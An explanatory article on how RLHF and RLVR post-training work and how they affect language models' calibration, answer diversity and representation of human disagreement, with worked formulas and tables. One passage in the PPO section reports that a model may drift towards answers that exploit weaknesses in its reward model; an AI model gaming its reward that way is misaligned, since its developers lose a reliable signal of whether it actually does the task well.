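# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and from verifiable rewards: effects on calibration, behaviour and the range of human opinion

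## How the two kinds of training work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) are methods for training a language model after it has learned to continue text. In both, the model writes answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In RLHF the score is a prediction of which answer people would prefer, while in RLVR a program or an answer key marks each answer right or wrong. The choice of method affects accuracy, and it can also change how sure a model sounds, whether it guesses or declines to answer, how much its answers vary, and how well they match the spread of opinion among people. Most current models have had both kinds of training, often with other stages in between, so it is hard to tell which stage caused which effect.

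### Base models and supervised fine-tuning

Training on rewards needs a model that can already write. A base model is a language model that has been pretrained on text but not yet trained to follow instructions or earn rewards. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Pretraining adjusts the model to make a very large collection of documents as probable as possible. To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A base model therefore has a distribution over many possible continuations of a question, some right, some wrong, and some not answers at all.

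Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows this distribution by imitation. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to make those answers probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains, from a statistical perspective, that SFT is limited because good example answers are expensive and qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct example to copy. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

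The example answers may also come from another model, in which case SFT is a form of distillation. A distilled reasoning model is trained by SFT on the chain of thought (the reasoning text before the answer) of an RLVR-trained model, but does not go through RLVR itself.

### Training on preferences

RLHF begins with comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks one. In one example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on many language models, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. The older model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking the latest sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The preference label records only that choice, so nobody can tell from it whether the rater valued the correct name, the caution or the fuller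 reply.

To turn choices into scores, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the comparisons. This is the reward model. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B to the gap between their scores r:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

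Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction. The scores are also shared by all raters, so if half firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, the best-fitting gap is zero, just as it would be if none of them had a preference.

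Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the better-scoring answers more probable in steps of limited size. Left to itself this process can go wrong. The reward model is imperfect, and as Liu and colleagues explain, the language model may drift towards answers that exploit its weaknesses. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the model's starting distribution. With π for the model in training and π₀ for the starting model, usually the SFT model, the goal is to maximise

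average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the model in training writes. An answer that has become twice as likely as it was at the start contributes log 2, or about 0.69, to that average. At β = 0.05 this costs some 0.035 points of reward. A larger β holds the model closer to where it began. The trade-off has an exact solution, from which much of RLHF's effect on the variety of answers follows.

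Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut to the same goal. It needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers during training, only a fixed set of pairs. For a chosen answer A and a rejected answer B, it maximises

log σ( β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). At the start π equals π₀, both inner logarithms are zero and σ is one half. Training then raises A relative to B, and β again governs how strongly the starting model holds the new one back. Because only the difference counts, the objective can improve even while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster.

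DPO appeals largely for practical reasons. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) compared it with PPO on the same prompts in *Tülu 3*, which documents a family of open models whose development was led by the Allen Institute for AI. PPO took roughly 28 hours on two machines and scored slightly lower on average than DPO, which took about 4 hours on one. They had not tuned the reward model, so the comparison is stronger evidence about computing time than about which method is better. "Preference training" covers both RLHF and DPO.

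### Training on checkable answers

RLVR keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model with a check. For example, an arithmetic question might ask how many rolls remain after a baker fills 14 trays with 12 rolls each and then sells 29. The check compares the model's answer with the one in the answer key, 139.

The model writes eight answers to the question, each with its own chain of thought. The answers differ because the program draws tokens at random. Suppose three end in 139, two end in 168 because they leave out the sale, and three contain arithmetic errors. A checker extracts the final number from each answer and compares it with the answer key. The three answers of 139 match and get a reward of 1, and the other five get 0.

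GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm for RLVR, then scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The mean here is 3/8 = 0.375. For rewards of 0 and 1, with k right answers out of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √15/8 ≈ 0.484. So each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The update makes every token in the right answers more probable and in the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to its answer's advantage. The model then answers a new batch of questions, and the cycle repeats.

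The advantages depend on how hard the question is for the model at that moment:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

A rare success produces a large update, and a unanimous group, in which the answers are all right or all wrong, produces none. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate how often groups are unanimous. The probability for a group of size G is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of success. If the model solves a question one time in twenty, about two-thirds of groups of eight produce no update. Across Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share at 44%. Two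 common variants of GRPO treat the standard deviation differently. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by it, so the advantages in the example become +0.625 and −0.375. DAPO discards unanimous groups, whose standard deviation is zero, and draws others.

The check covers only the final answer. *Learn More with Less* (Yi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) writes out the usual reward for mathematics, which is 1 if the answer equals the reference and 0 otherwise, so a chain of thought with two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one.

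GRPO and RLVR are different things, although papers often use them together. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and used it with a learned reward model, 64 answers per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04. That reward model had learned from the correctness of answers, so this case falls somewhere between the two kinds of training. Tülu 3 introduced the name RLVR and used PPO as the algorithm.

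### Where the rewards differ

A preference reward can cover any prompt for which somebody can compare two answers, including advice, fiction and politics. A verifiable reward needs a task whose answer can be checked. Tülu 3 used about 30,000 such prompts, covering school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with testable constraints, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. Coding tasks, where a program runs the model's code against test cases, are now common too. RLVR in the strict sense leaves out questions on which informed people disagree, because they have no answer key.

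The errors also differ in kind. Human choices are noisy and subjective, and raters differ for reasons other than error. A checker gives the same answer the same mark every time, so any error repeats. In *Olmo 3*, which documents a later open model family from the Allen Institute, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that they had to generate many of their coding tests with a model. They kept a problem if its sample solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and removed the tests it failed. The "verifiable" reward therefore depends on passing a filtered set of machine-written tests, which does not guarantee that the code is correct.

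The KL penalty is a standard part of RLHF, and DPO has it built in. In RLVR it is optional, and recent work often drops it. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leave it out to encourage exploration. Ettinger and colleagues also left it out when training OLMo 3, and report that training remained stable and the model did not over-optimise its rewards. In earlier work on Tülu 3, a weaker penalty let the model move further from its starting point, and average benchmark scores typically fell. The set-ups differ in too many ways to settle whether the penalty is needed, but OLMo 3's mix of training tasks may have helped. Ettinger and colleagues found that training on several kinds of task protected general chat quality, which training on a single kind eroded.

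β values from different papers can't be compared directly when the papers use different reward scales. Tülu 3 used a reward of 10 for a correct answer, so its β of 0.05 counted a tenth as much relative to the reward as it would have with a reward of 1.

### The Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 recipes

Few developers publish full details of their training. When Tülu 3 came out in November 2024, none of the top 50 models on the public ranking Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data, according to Lambert and colleagues. The two Allen Institute families are exceptions. Their data, code and intermediate models from every stage are public, so studies that try to separate the effects of the stages often use them. Both families are trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

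| Stage | Tülu 3, 8-billion-parameter version | OLMo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 3.1, from Meta | OLMo 3 Base |
| SFT | about 939,000 prompts with example answers | about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning text mainly from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 |
| DPO | 271,409 pairs, most with preference labels from GPT-4o | 200,000 pairs, each with one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model |
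| Reinforcement learning | 29,946 prompts, automatic checks only, PPO, β = 0.05 | 104,869 prompts, automatic checks plus a judge model for chat, a variant of GRPO, no KL penalty |

RLVR added little to Tülu 3's average benchmark score. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average over the development benchmarks rose from 60.6 after SFT to 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 after RLVR. RLVR helped most on the skills it targeted, adding 3.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At 70 billion parameters, the average did not change after RLVR. Any difference between the finished Tülu 3 and its base model therefore mostly reflects the effects of SFT and DPO.

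*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares the three lines of OLMo 3 models. Think writes a long chain of thought before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. Instruct starts from the Think model after SFT, continues SFT on data without reasoning text, and then goes through its own DPO and reinforcement learning. RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning to the base model, with separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mix. RL-Zero is the closest of the three to RLVR alone, at least in the versions whose rewards come only from checks.

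The OLMo 3 documentation gives the most detailed recent account of how laboratories combine the two rewards. Preference training, in the form of DPO, comes before reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues note that most recent efforts to build reasoning models had skipped preference training, and they brought it back to improve capability. In a single-run test on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, the average over a set of benchmarks was 70.1 after SFT alone, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with RLVR added, and 74.1 with both. The reinforcement learning stage itself uses both kinds of reward. Automatic checks score answers to mathematics, code and instruction-following prompts. A language model scores answers to general chat prompts, about a fifth of the total, between 0 and 1, using a reference answer for some prompts. Lambert and colleagues had instead added a reward model's score to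 the verifiable reward on the same mathematics problems, and got worse and noisier results.

The finished model still reflects the balance between the rewards. When the OLMo 3 team trained the 32-billion-parameter Think model for about three times as many steps, its score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 72.5 to 78.1, while its score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares chat answers, fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

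### Misleading labels

Research papers seldom describe models in this much detail. They write "RLHF model" and "RLVR model", and both names can mislead.

"RLHF model" usually means a model tuned to follow instructions, often one with "Instruct" or "Chat" in its name. Such a model may have been trained with DPO instead of RLHF, and it may also have had RLVR. OLMo 3 Instruct, for example, answers without a chain of thought, like an ordinary chat model, but some of its SFT data came from reasoning models, and its last training stage was reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. That stage raised the 32-billion-parameter version's score on the 2025 AIME from 23.3 to 57.9. If such a model is overconfident, preference training may not be the cause.

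Models called "RLVR models" or "reasoning models" are often distilled from other models. Ettinger and colleagues point out that OpenThoughts3 and S1, two well-known open reasoning efforts, used only SFT, and that SmolLM3 used SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning. None of these models was trained directly on verifiable rewards. Their habits may come from a teacher trained with RLVR, but could equally come from the choice of training examples.

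Even the term "base model" does not always mean a model fresh from pretraining. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compare RLVR models with what they call their base models, but the base in the main comparison is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a distilled reasoning model. This design isolates the effect of further RLVR on a model that already reasons at length, so it cannot show what RLVR does to a model that has only been pretrained.

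The preferences used in training from "human feedback" do not always come from humans. For most of the Tülu 3 preference data, GPT-4o rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. For OLMo 3 Think, the chosen answer came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, without any person or model comparing the two, on the assumption that the stronger model's answer is better.

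## Confidence, calibration and human disagreement are different quantities

Researchers use "uncertain" as loosely as "RLHF model". It can describe a model that may not know the answer, an outcome that nobody can predict, or a question on which people disagree. Training can change one of these without changing the others. To interpret a finding that a method makes models overconfident, readers therefore need to know what the confidence was about and how the researchers measured it.

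### Three kinds of uncertainty

A model's doubt about its own answer, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from missing knowledge, and more training data could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome, and it remains however much the model learns. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a fair coin, whose next toss no model can predict with certainty. Disagreement among people is a property of a population, and it can exist even when every person is sure of their own view. Researchers who work with labelled text call this human label variation, a term from *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022).

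Benchmarks usually keep only the majority label, so if 60% of annotators call a post hateful and 40% do not, the "correct" answer is "hateful". Suppose a model labels many posts with this same split, and always gives the majority label with 100% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated because its accuracy is also 100%, but its output doesn't show that 40% of annotators disagreed with each label.

Calibration is always measured against a particular event. Suppose 60% of annotators label each item in a set "hateful", and a model gives that label a probability of 60%. Judged against the majority label, the model would look badly underconfident, because its answer is right every time. If the task is instead to predict what one randomly chosen annotator will say, 60% is calibrated and 100% is 40 points too high.

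Disagreement resembles randomness in that the next annotator's label is as hard to predict as a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, so Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, class human label variation as aleatoric. They also point out that an overall split can misrepresent the groups within it. If most of the 40% in the minority belong to a community that uses the post's wording as a joke, someone who knows the annotators' backgrounds can predict much of what looked random.

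The share of people who hold a view is also different from the probability that the view is true. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) cite a survey in which about 10% of American adults think the Earth is flat, and argue that a model with access to the science should not give that answer a 10% probability. They also criticise research that treats the share of annotators who choose an answer as the probability that it is correct. This criticism is weaker for the hateful post, where there may be no fact beyond people's opinions for the majority to be right or wrong about.

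Researchers disagree about where epistemic uncertainty ends and randomness begins. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two hypotheses, that an event is certain to happen or that it is certain not to. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at a maximum under definitions that measure how far the remaining hypotheses differ, but close to zero under definitions that count them. The boundary also shifts during conversation, since a question too vague to answer becomes answerable once the model asks what the user meant.

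### Scoring confidence

Suppose a model answers N questions and gives a confidence c for each answer. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Three measures are the most common in the literature.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width. Within each bin b, which holds n_b answers, it compares average confidence with accuracy, and then averages the gaps:

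ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − y)²

AUROC ignores the scale of the confidence and looks only at the order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

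Lower ECE and Brier scores are better, as is a higher AUROC. If a model gives 90% confidence for each of 100 answers and 60 are right, all the answers fall into one bin and ECE is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. The Brier score is (60 × 0.1² + 40 × 0.9²)/100 = 0.33. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie in confidence, so AUROC is 0.5. The table compares this case with three others that have the same accuracy.

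| Confidence in 100 answers, 60 of them right | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 50 answers (45 right), 30% for the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 99% for every right answer, 98% for every wrong one | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

A model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. The model in the last row is severely overconfident, yet its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, so a user who knew this could set a cut-off between 98% and 99%.

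The Brier score responds to both faults. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the standard decomposition for reports that take a limited number of values:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far the bins' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy a, and uncertainty is a(1 − a), which depends only on accuracy. When the model states 90% for every answer, reliability is 0.09, resolution is 0 and uncertainty is 0.24. Stating 60% for every answer instead lowers reliability to 0. The model in the third row also has a reliability of 0, and its resolution of 0.09 lowers its score to 0.15.

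Brier is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for stating c is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest at c = p. Some training methods base a reward on this property. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, as *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) notes. The second and third rows show that a model that can tell its strong answers from its weak ones can state 60% for all of them without worsening its ECE.

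AUROC also has weaknesses. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that some instruction-tuned models scored well on multiple-choice questions while using little more than two levels of confidence. They tended to state 95% when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when it was not and they had to pick the nearest one. Their AUROC rose because the models could use the list of options to detect their own mistakes.

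### When accuracy rises, ECE can fall by itself

RLVR is meant to raise accuracy, and higher accuracy alone can lower an overconfident model's ECE. If a model states 95% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time, its ECE is 0.35. If training raises accuracy to 80% and the model still always states 95%, its ECE falls to 0.15 and its Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.18. Its AUROC stays at 0.5, because its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

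*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that the effect is large in practice, with a correlation of −0.670 between calibration error and accuracy across mainstream model families and benchmarks. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that at very high accuracy, a uniformly confident model can get a deceptively low ECE. One remedy is to compare models on questions where their accuracy is similar. Yoon and colleagues therefore included two sets of factual questions, since a long chain of thought does little to improve answers that depend on recall.

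Another remedy is to count only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this measure positive calibration error (PCE). It prevents a drop in underconfidence on some answers from hiding a rise in overconfidence on others. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, half with 50% confidence and half with 90%, and 70% of each half are correct. ECE is 0.20 and PCE is 0.10. If training then raises the lower confidence to 70% and the higher to 95% without changing accuracy, ECE falls to 0.125 while PCE rises to 0.125.

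PCE still depends on accuracy. In the example where the model always states 95%, every bin is overconfident, so PCE falls by the same amount as ECE when accuracy improves. If PCE rises during training that also improves accuracy, this is therefore strong evidence of overconfidence, because the gain in accuracy should have lowered it. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and found that its PCE on problems from the 2024 AIME rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, so the result concerns additional RLVR.

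### Three ways to read a model's confidence

All these measures take the confidence as given, but researchers get it from a language model in several ways.

Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities the model gives to the words of its answer. For an answer with three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, Ma and colleagues multiply the values to get 0.36. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean, which gives 0.71 and does not penalise long answers. Agreement among samples requires running the same question several times. If seven of ten runs end in the same answer, confidence in it is 70%. Stated confidence is the percentage or phrase, such as "almost certain", that the model writes when asked how confident it is. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*,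 also had a second model judge how much doubt an answer's hedging conveyed. In their tests of 80 models, this measure did better than both token probabilities and stated numbers.

Even in an ideal model, token probabilities and agreement between samples can be expected to diverge from stated confidence. Wagner and Abend imagine a coin that lands heads, say, 60% of the time. A model that must predict the next toss, and is meant to be right as often as possible, should answer "heads" every time. The token probability of "heads" is then close to 1, and ten samples all agree. Asked for the chance of heads, the same model should state 60%. On this view, much of the overconfidence that researchers find in token probabilities is a category error, because a model trained to give the best answer was never supposed to match its token probabilities to the actual chance of each outcome.

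That argument is persuasive about what a reward for correct answers encourages, but token probabilities may still rank answers well when their scale is wrong. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on correctness alone, using HotpotQA questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Afterwards, the ECE was almost the same for the model's stated confidence (0.37) and for the probability of the answer's tokens (0.36). However, stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all (AUROC 0.50), while token probabilities did so moderately well (AUROC 0.72). Damani and colleagues attribute the inflated token probabilities to the chain of thought, in which the model has usually settled on an answer before it writes the final one.

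In other models, stated confidence is more inflated than token-probability confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two measures for several instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The models got only 16% to 29% of the questions right, and their average stated confidence was 25 to 60 points above their average token-probability confidence. Their training histories are mixed, so the gap cannot be attributed to preference training or to RLVR.

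Agreement among samples carries information that stated confidence lacks. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested two models trained with RLVR and one distilled reasoning model. On mathematics with two samples per question, stated confidence averaged over the samples had an AUROC of 0.73, and agreement had 0.71. An unweighted average of the two measures reached 0.84. Neither measure alone reached that score with eight samples, so the gain came from more than averaging out noise.

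The choice of prompt can decide whether token probability or stated confidence looks like the better measure of a model's confidence. Kim and Kang tested five instruction-tuned models on four question sets. They kept each model's answer and stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. After the bare question, token confidence averaged 0.15 and had an AUROC of 0.57. After the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability, it averaged 0.73 and had an AUROC of 0.76. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 in both cases, so it did better than token confidence after the bare question but worse after the original prompt. The measure with the better ECE also changed with the prompt in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Comparisons of a model before and after training therefore need to use the same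 prompt, and even then a change in token confidence may partly reflect a change in how the model responds to that prompt.

Some researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that, in the reasoning models it examines, the probe was almost perfectly calibrated while stated confidence was systematically too high. A model's activations can therefore contain information about correctness that its stated confidence does not reflect. Probes do not always detect such information, and the one that Damani and colleagues fitted to their RLVR model had an AUROC of only 0.55.

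### Measuring predictions of disagreement

ECE does not measure how well a model represents the 40% who do not find the post hateful. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They scored an imaginary classifier that reports the exact human shares for every item. It always picks the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, yet its ECE was 0.25. RoBERTa, an older text classifier that had no access to those shares, had a lower (better) ECE of 0.14. A standard correction that rescales the model's probabilities cut RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but its average distance from the human shares only shrank from 0.26 to 0.22.

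For disagreement prediction, researchers compare the shares directly. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, use two measures to compare RLHF and RLVR models. Let p be the share of annotators who give an item a positive label, such as "hateful", and q the share that the model predicts. The variance of the human labels is p(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at an even split. The measures are:

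variance correlation = the correlation, across items, between p(1 − p) and q(1 − q)

distance between shares = the average of |p − q| across items

A higher variance correlation means the model is better at identifying the items people disagree on, and a lower distance means its predicted split is closer to the true one. For the post with p = 0.6, a model that predicts unanimous agreement on "hateful" has a variance of 0, compared with the true value of 0.24, and a distance of 0.4. A model that predicts q = 0.4 gets the variance exactly right but puts the majority on the wrong side. This error affects only the distance, which is 0.2.

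The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. In an example from Ni and colleagues, the true shares for two items are 0.33 and 0.40. Predictions of 0.40 and 0.33 are off by only 0.07 on average, but they make the wrong item look more contentious. Predictions of 0.15 and 0.40 have a larger average error, 0.09, but get the order right.

The predicted share q can come from asking the model what proportion of people would choose a label, or from sampling its own label many times. Sampling assumes that a model's answers vary in the same way as people's, and the evidence for that is weak. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the spread of 40 responses per text from each of four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with the spread of human labels for the emotions in 2,000 Reddit comments. The correlations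 were between 0.20 and 0.24. Each comment had only three to five annotators, so the human spread is a rough estimate, which limits how high any correlation could be. But a much smaller model trained on labels from the same collection reached 0.47, so noise in the labels does not fully explain the low correlations. In content moderation, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that when models chose a label that no annotator had chosen, larger models were more confident in that choice than smaller ones.

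## What answers each reward favours

Sampling a model many times can reveal how people disagree only if training has left the right variety in its answers. A short calculation gives the distribution of answers that maximises a given reward under a given KL penalty. Real training may stop early or reach a different distribution, but the calculation helps separate the effects of the reward from those of the training procedure.

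### The optimum under a KL penalty

Both kinds of training can use the KL-penalised objective. If answer y to a prompt has starting probability π₀(y) and reward r(y), the best possible distribution is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective gives

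average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term on the right does not depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimal solution.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. A small β gives the evidence more weight. For two answers A and B, Z cancels and only the odds remain:

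π\*(A)/π\*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

A small difference in reward can therefore produce a very large difference in probability. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two answers that start equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

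### Slight majorities in preference training

Suppose a prompt has two acceptable answers. The model initially gives the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, and 60% of raters prefer the first. Since the model already matches the raters, one might expect training to leave these proportions unchanged.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The model's starting odds are also 1.5. When the penalty strength β is 1, the optimal odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a split of about 69/31. When β is 0.1, the optimal odds are the starting odds times 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which gives a split of roughly 99/1. The model would stay at 60/40 only if the penalty were infinitely strong.

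The reward model has learned the size of the majority correctly, but the exponential in the formula turns a modest majority into near-unanimity, even if no rater holds a strong view. The same calculation applies to DPO, to the extent that its training reaches the optimum.

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the starting model's fluency and diversity, while GX-Chen and colleagues argue that collapse is often built into penalised objectives. Both views are consistent with the formula, since a large β preserves variety and a small one can remove nearly all of it. The penalty also affects whether training favours answers with higher rewards or answers that were already likely under the starting model. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one answer had a reward of 0.75, and another had a reward of 1 but was nearly seven times less likely under the starting model.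 According to the formula, the two become equally likely at β ≈ 0.13. Consistent with this, the trained model switched from the first answer to the second between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually disregards a minority preference. Without a KL penalty, this happens even when the majority is only 51%, because the majority's preferred answer has a slightly higher reward and the model maximises its average reward by always giving that answer.

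A strong penalty can also suppress a preference, because it preserves the starting model's leanings. Suppose the model starts at 99/1 in favour of the first answer, but 60% of raters prefer the second. At β = 1 the optimum is 98.5/1.5, so the answer most raters prefer rarely appears. At β = 0.05 the second answer gets 97%, so the minority's choice almost disappears. A β of about 0.08 would reproduce the raters' 40/60 split, but a different starting split would need a different β. Xiao and colleagues show that at β = 1 the optimum matches the raters only if the starting model gives both answers equal probability. Their argument holds even for a reward model that represents human preferences perfectly, so better preference data would not remove the problem.

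Xiao and colleagues also checked how unevenly real starting models divide probability between responses. For each prompt, they drew two responses and compared the probabilities the starting model gave them. In both Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B, one response usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible. If every token has a probability of one half, a response that is 20 tokens longer is about a million times less likely.

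This evidence is about exact wordings, so it is weaker evidence about opinions. An opinion's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways of expressing it, and two responses with very different probabilities may express the same view. If all the wordings of a view earn the same reward, the formula applies to the view as a whole. The relevant starting split between two views may then be 60/40, even when individual texts differ in probability by a factor of a million.

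Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. The optimum is then proportional to exp(r(y)) and no longer depends on the starting model. In the example above, this gives exactly 60/40. Applied to every possible text, the bonus would also spread probability over gibberish, so they give it only to responses to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. With Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the average KL divergence between the trained model's split and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57, which is still a large mismatch. At β = 0.1, the average response also grew from 131 tokens to more than 200, so the change affected more than the balance between preferences.

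### Right answers keep their proportions

A correctness reward has a different optimum because every right answer earns the same reward. Suppose a mathematics question has one right final answer, which the model can reach by two derivations. Derivation A starts with probability 0.2, derivation B with 0.1, and wrong answers make up the remaining 0.7. A and B both earn a reward of 1, so the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, exp(1/β), before normalising. The table compares the result with the preference example that started at 60/40.

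| β | Preference reward: first / second answer | Correctness reward: A / B / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% / 40% | 20% / 10% / 70% |
| 1 | 69% / 31% | 36% / 18% / 46% |
| 0.5 | 77% / 23% | 51% / 25% / 24% |
| 0.1 | 98.9% / 1.1% | 66.7% / 33.3% / 0.01% |
| 0.05 | 99.98% / 0.02% | 66.7% / 33.3% / almost 0 |

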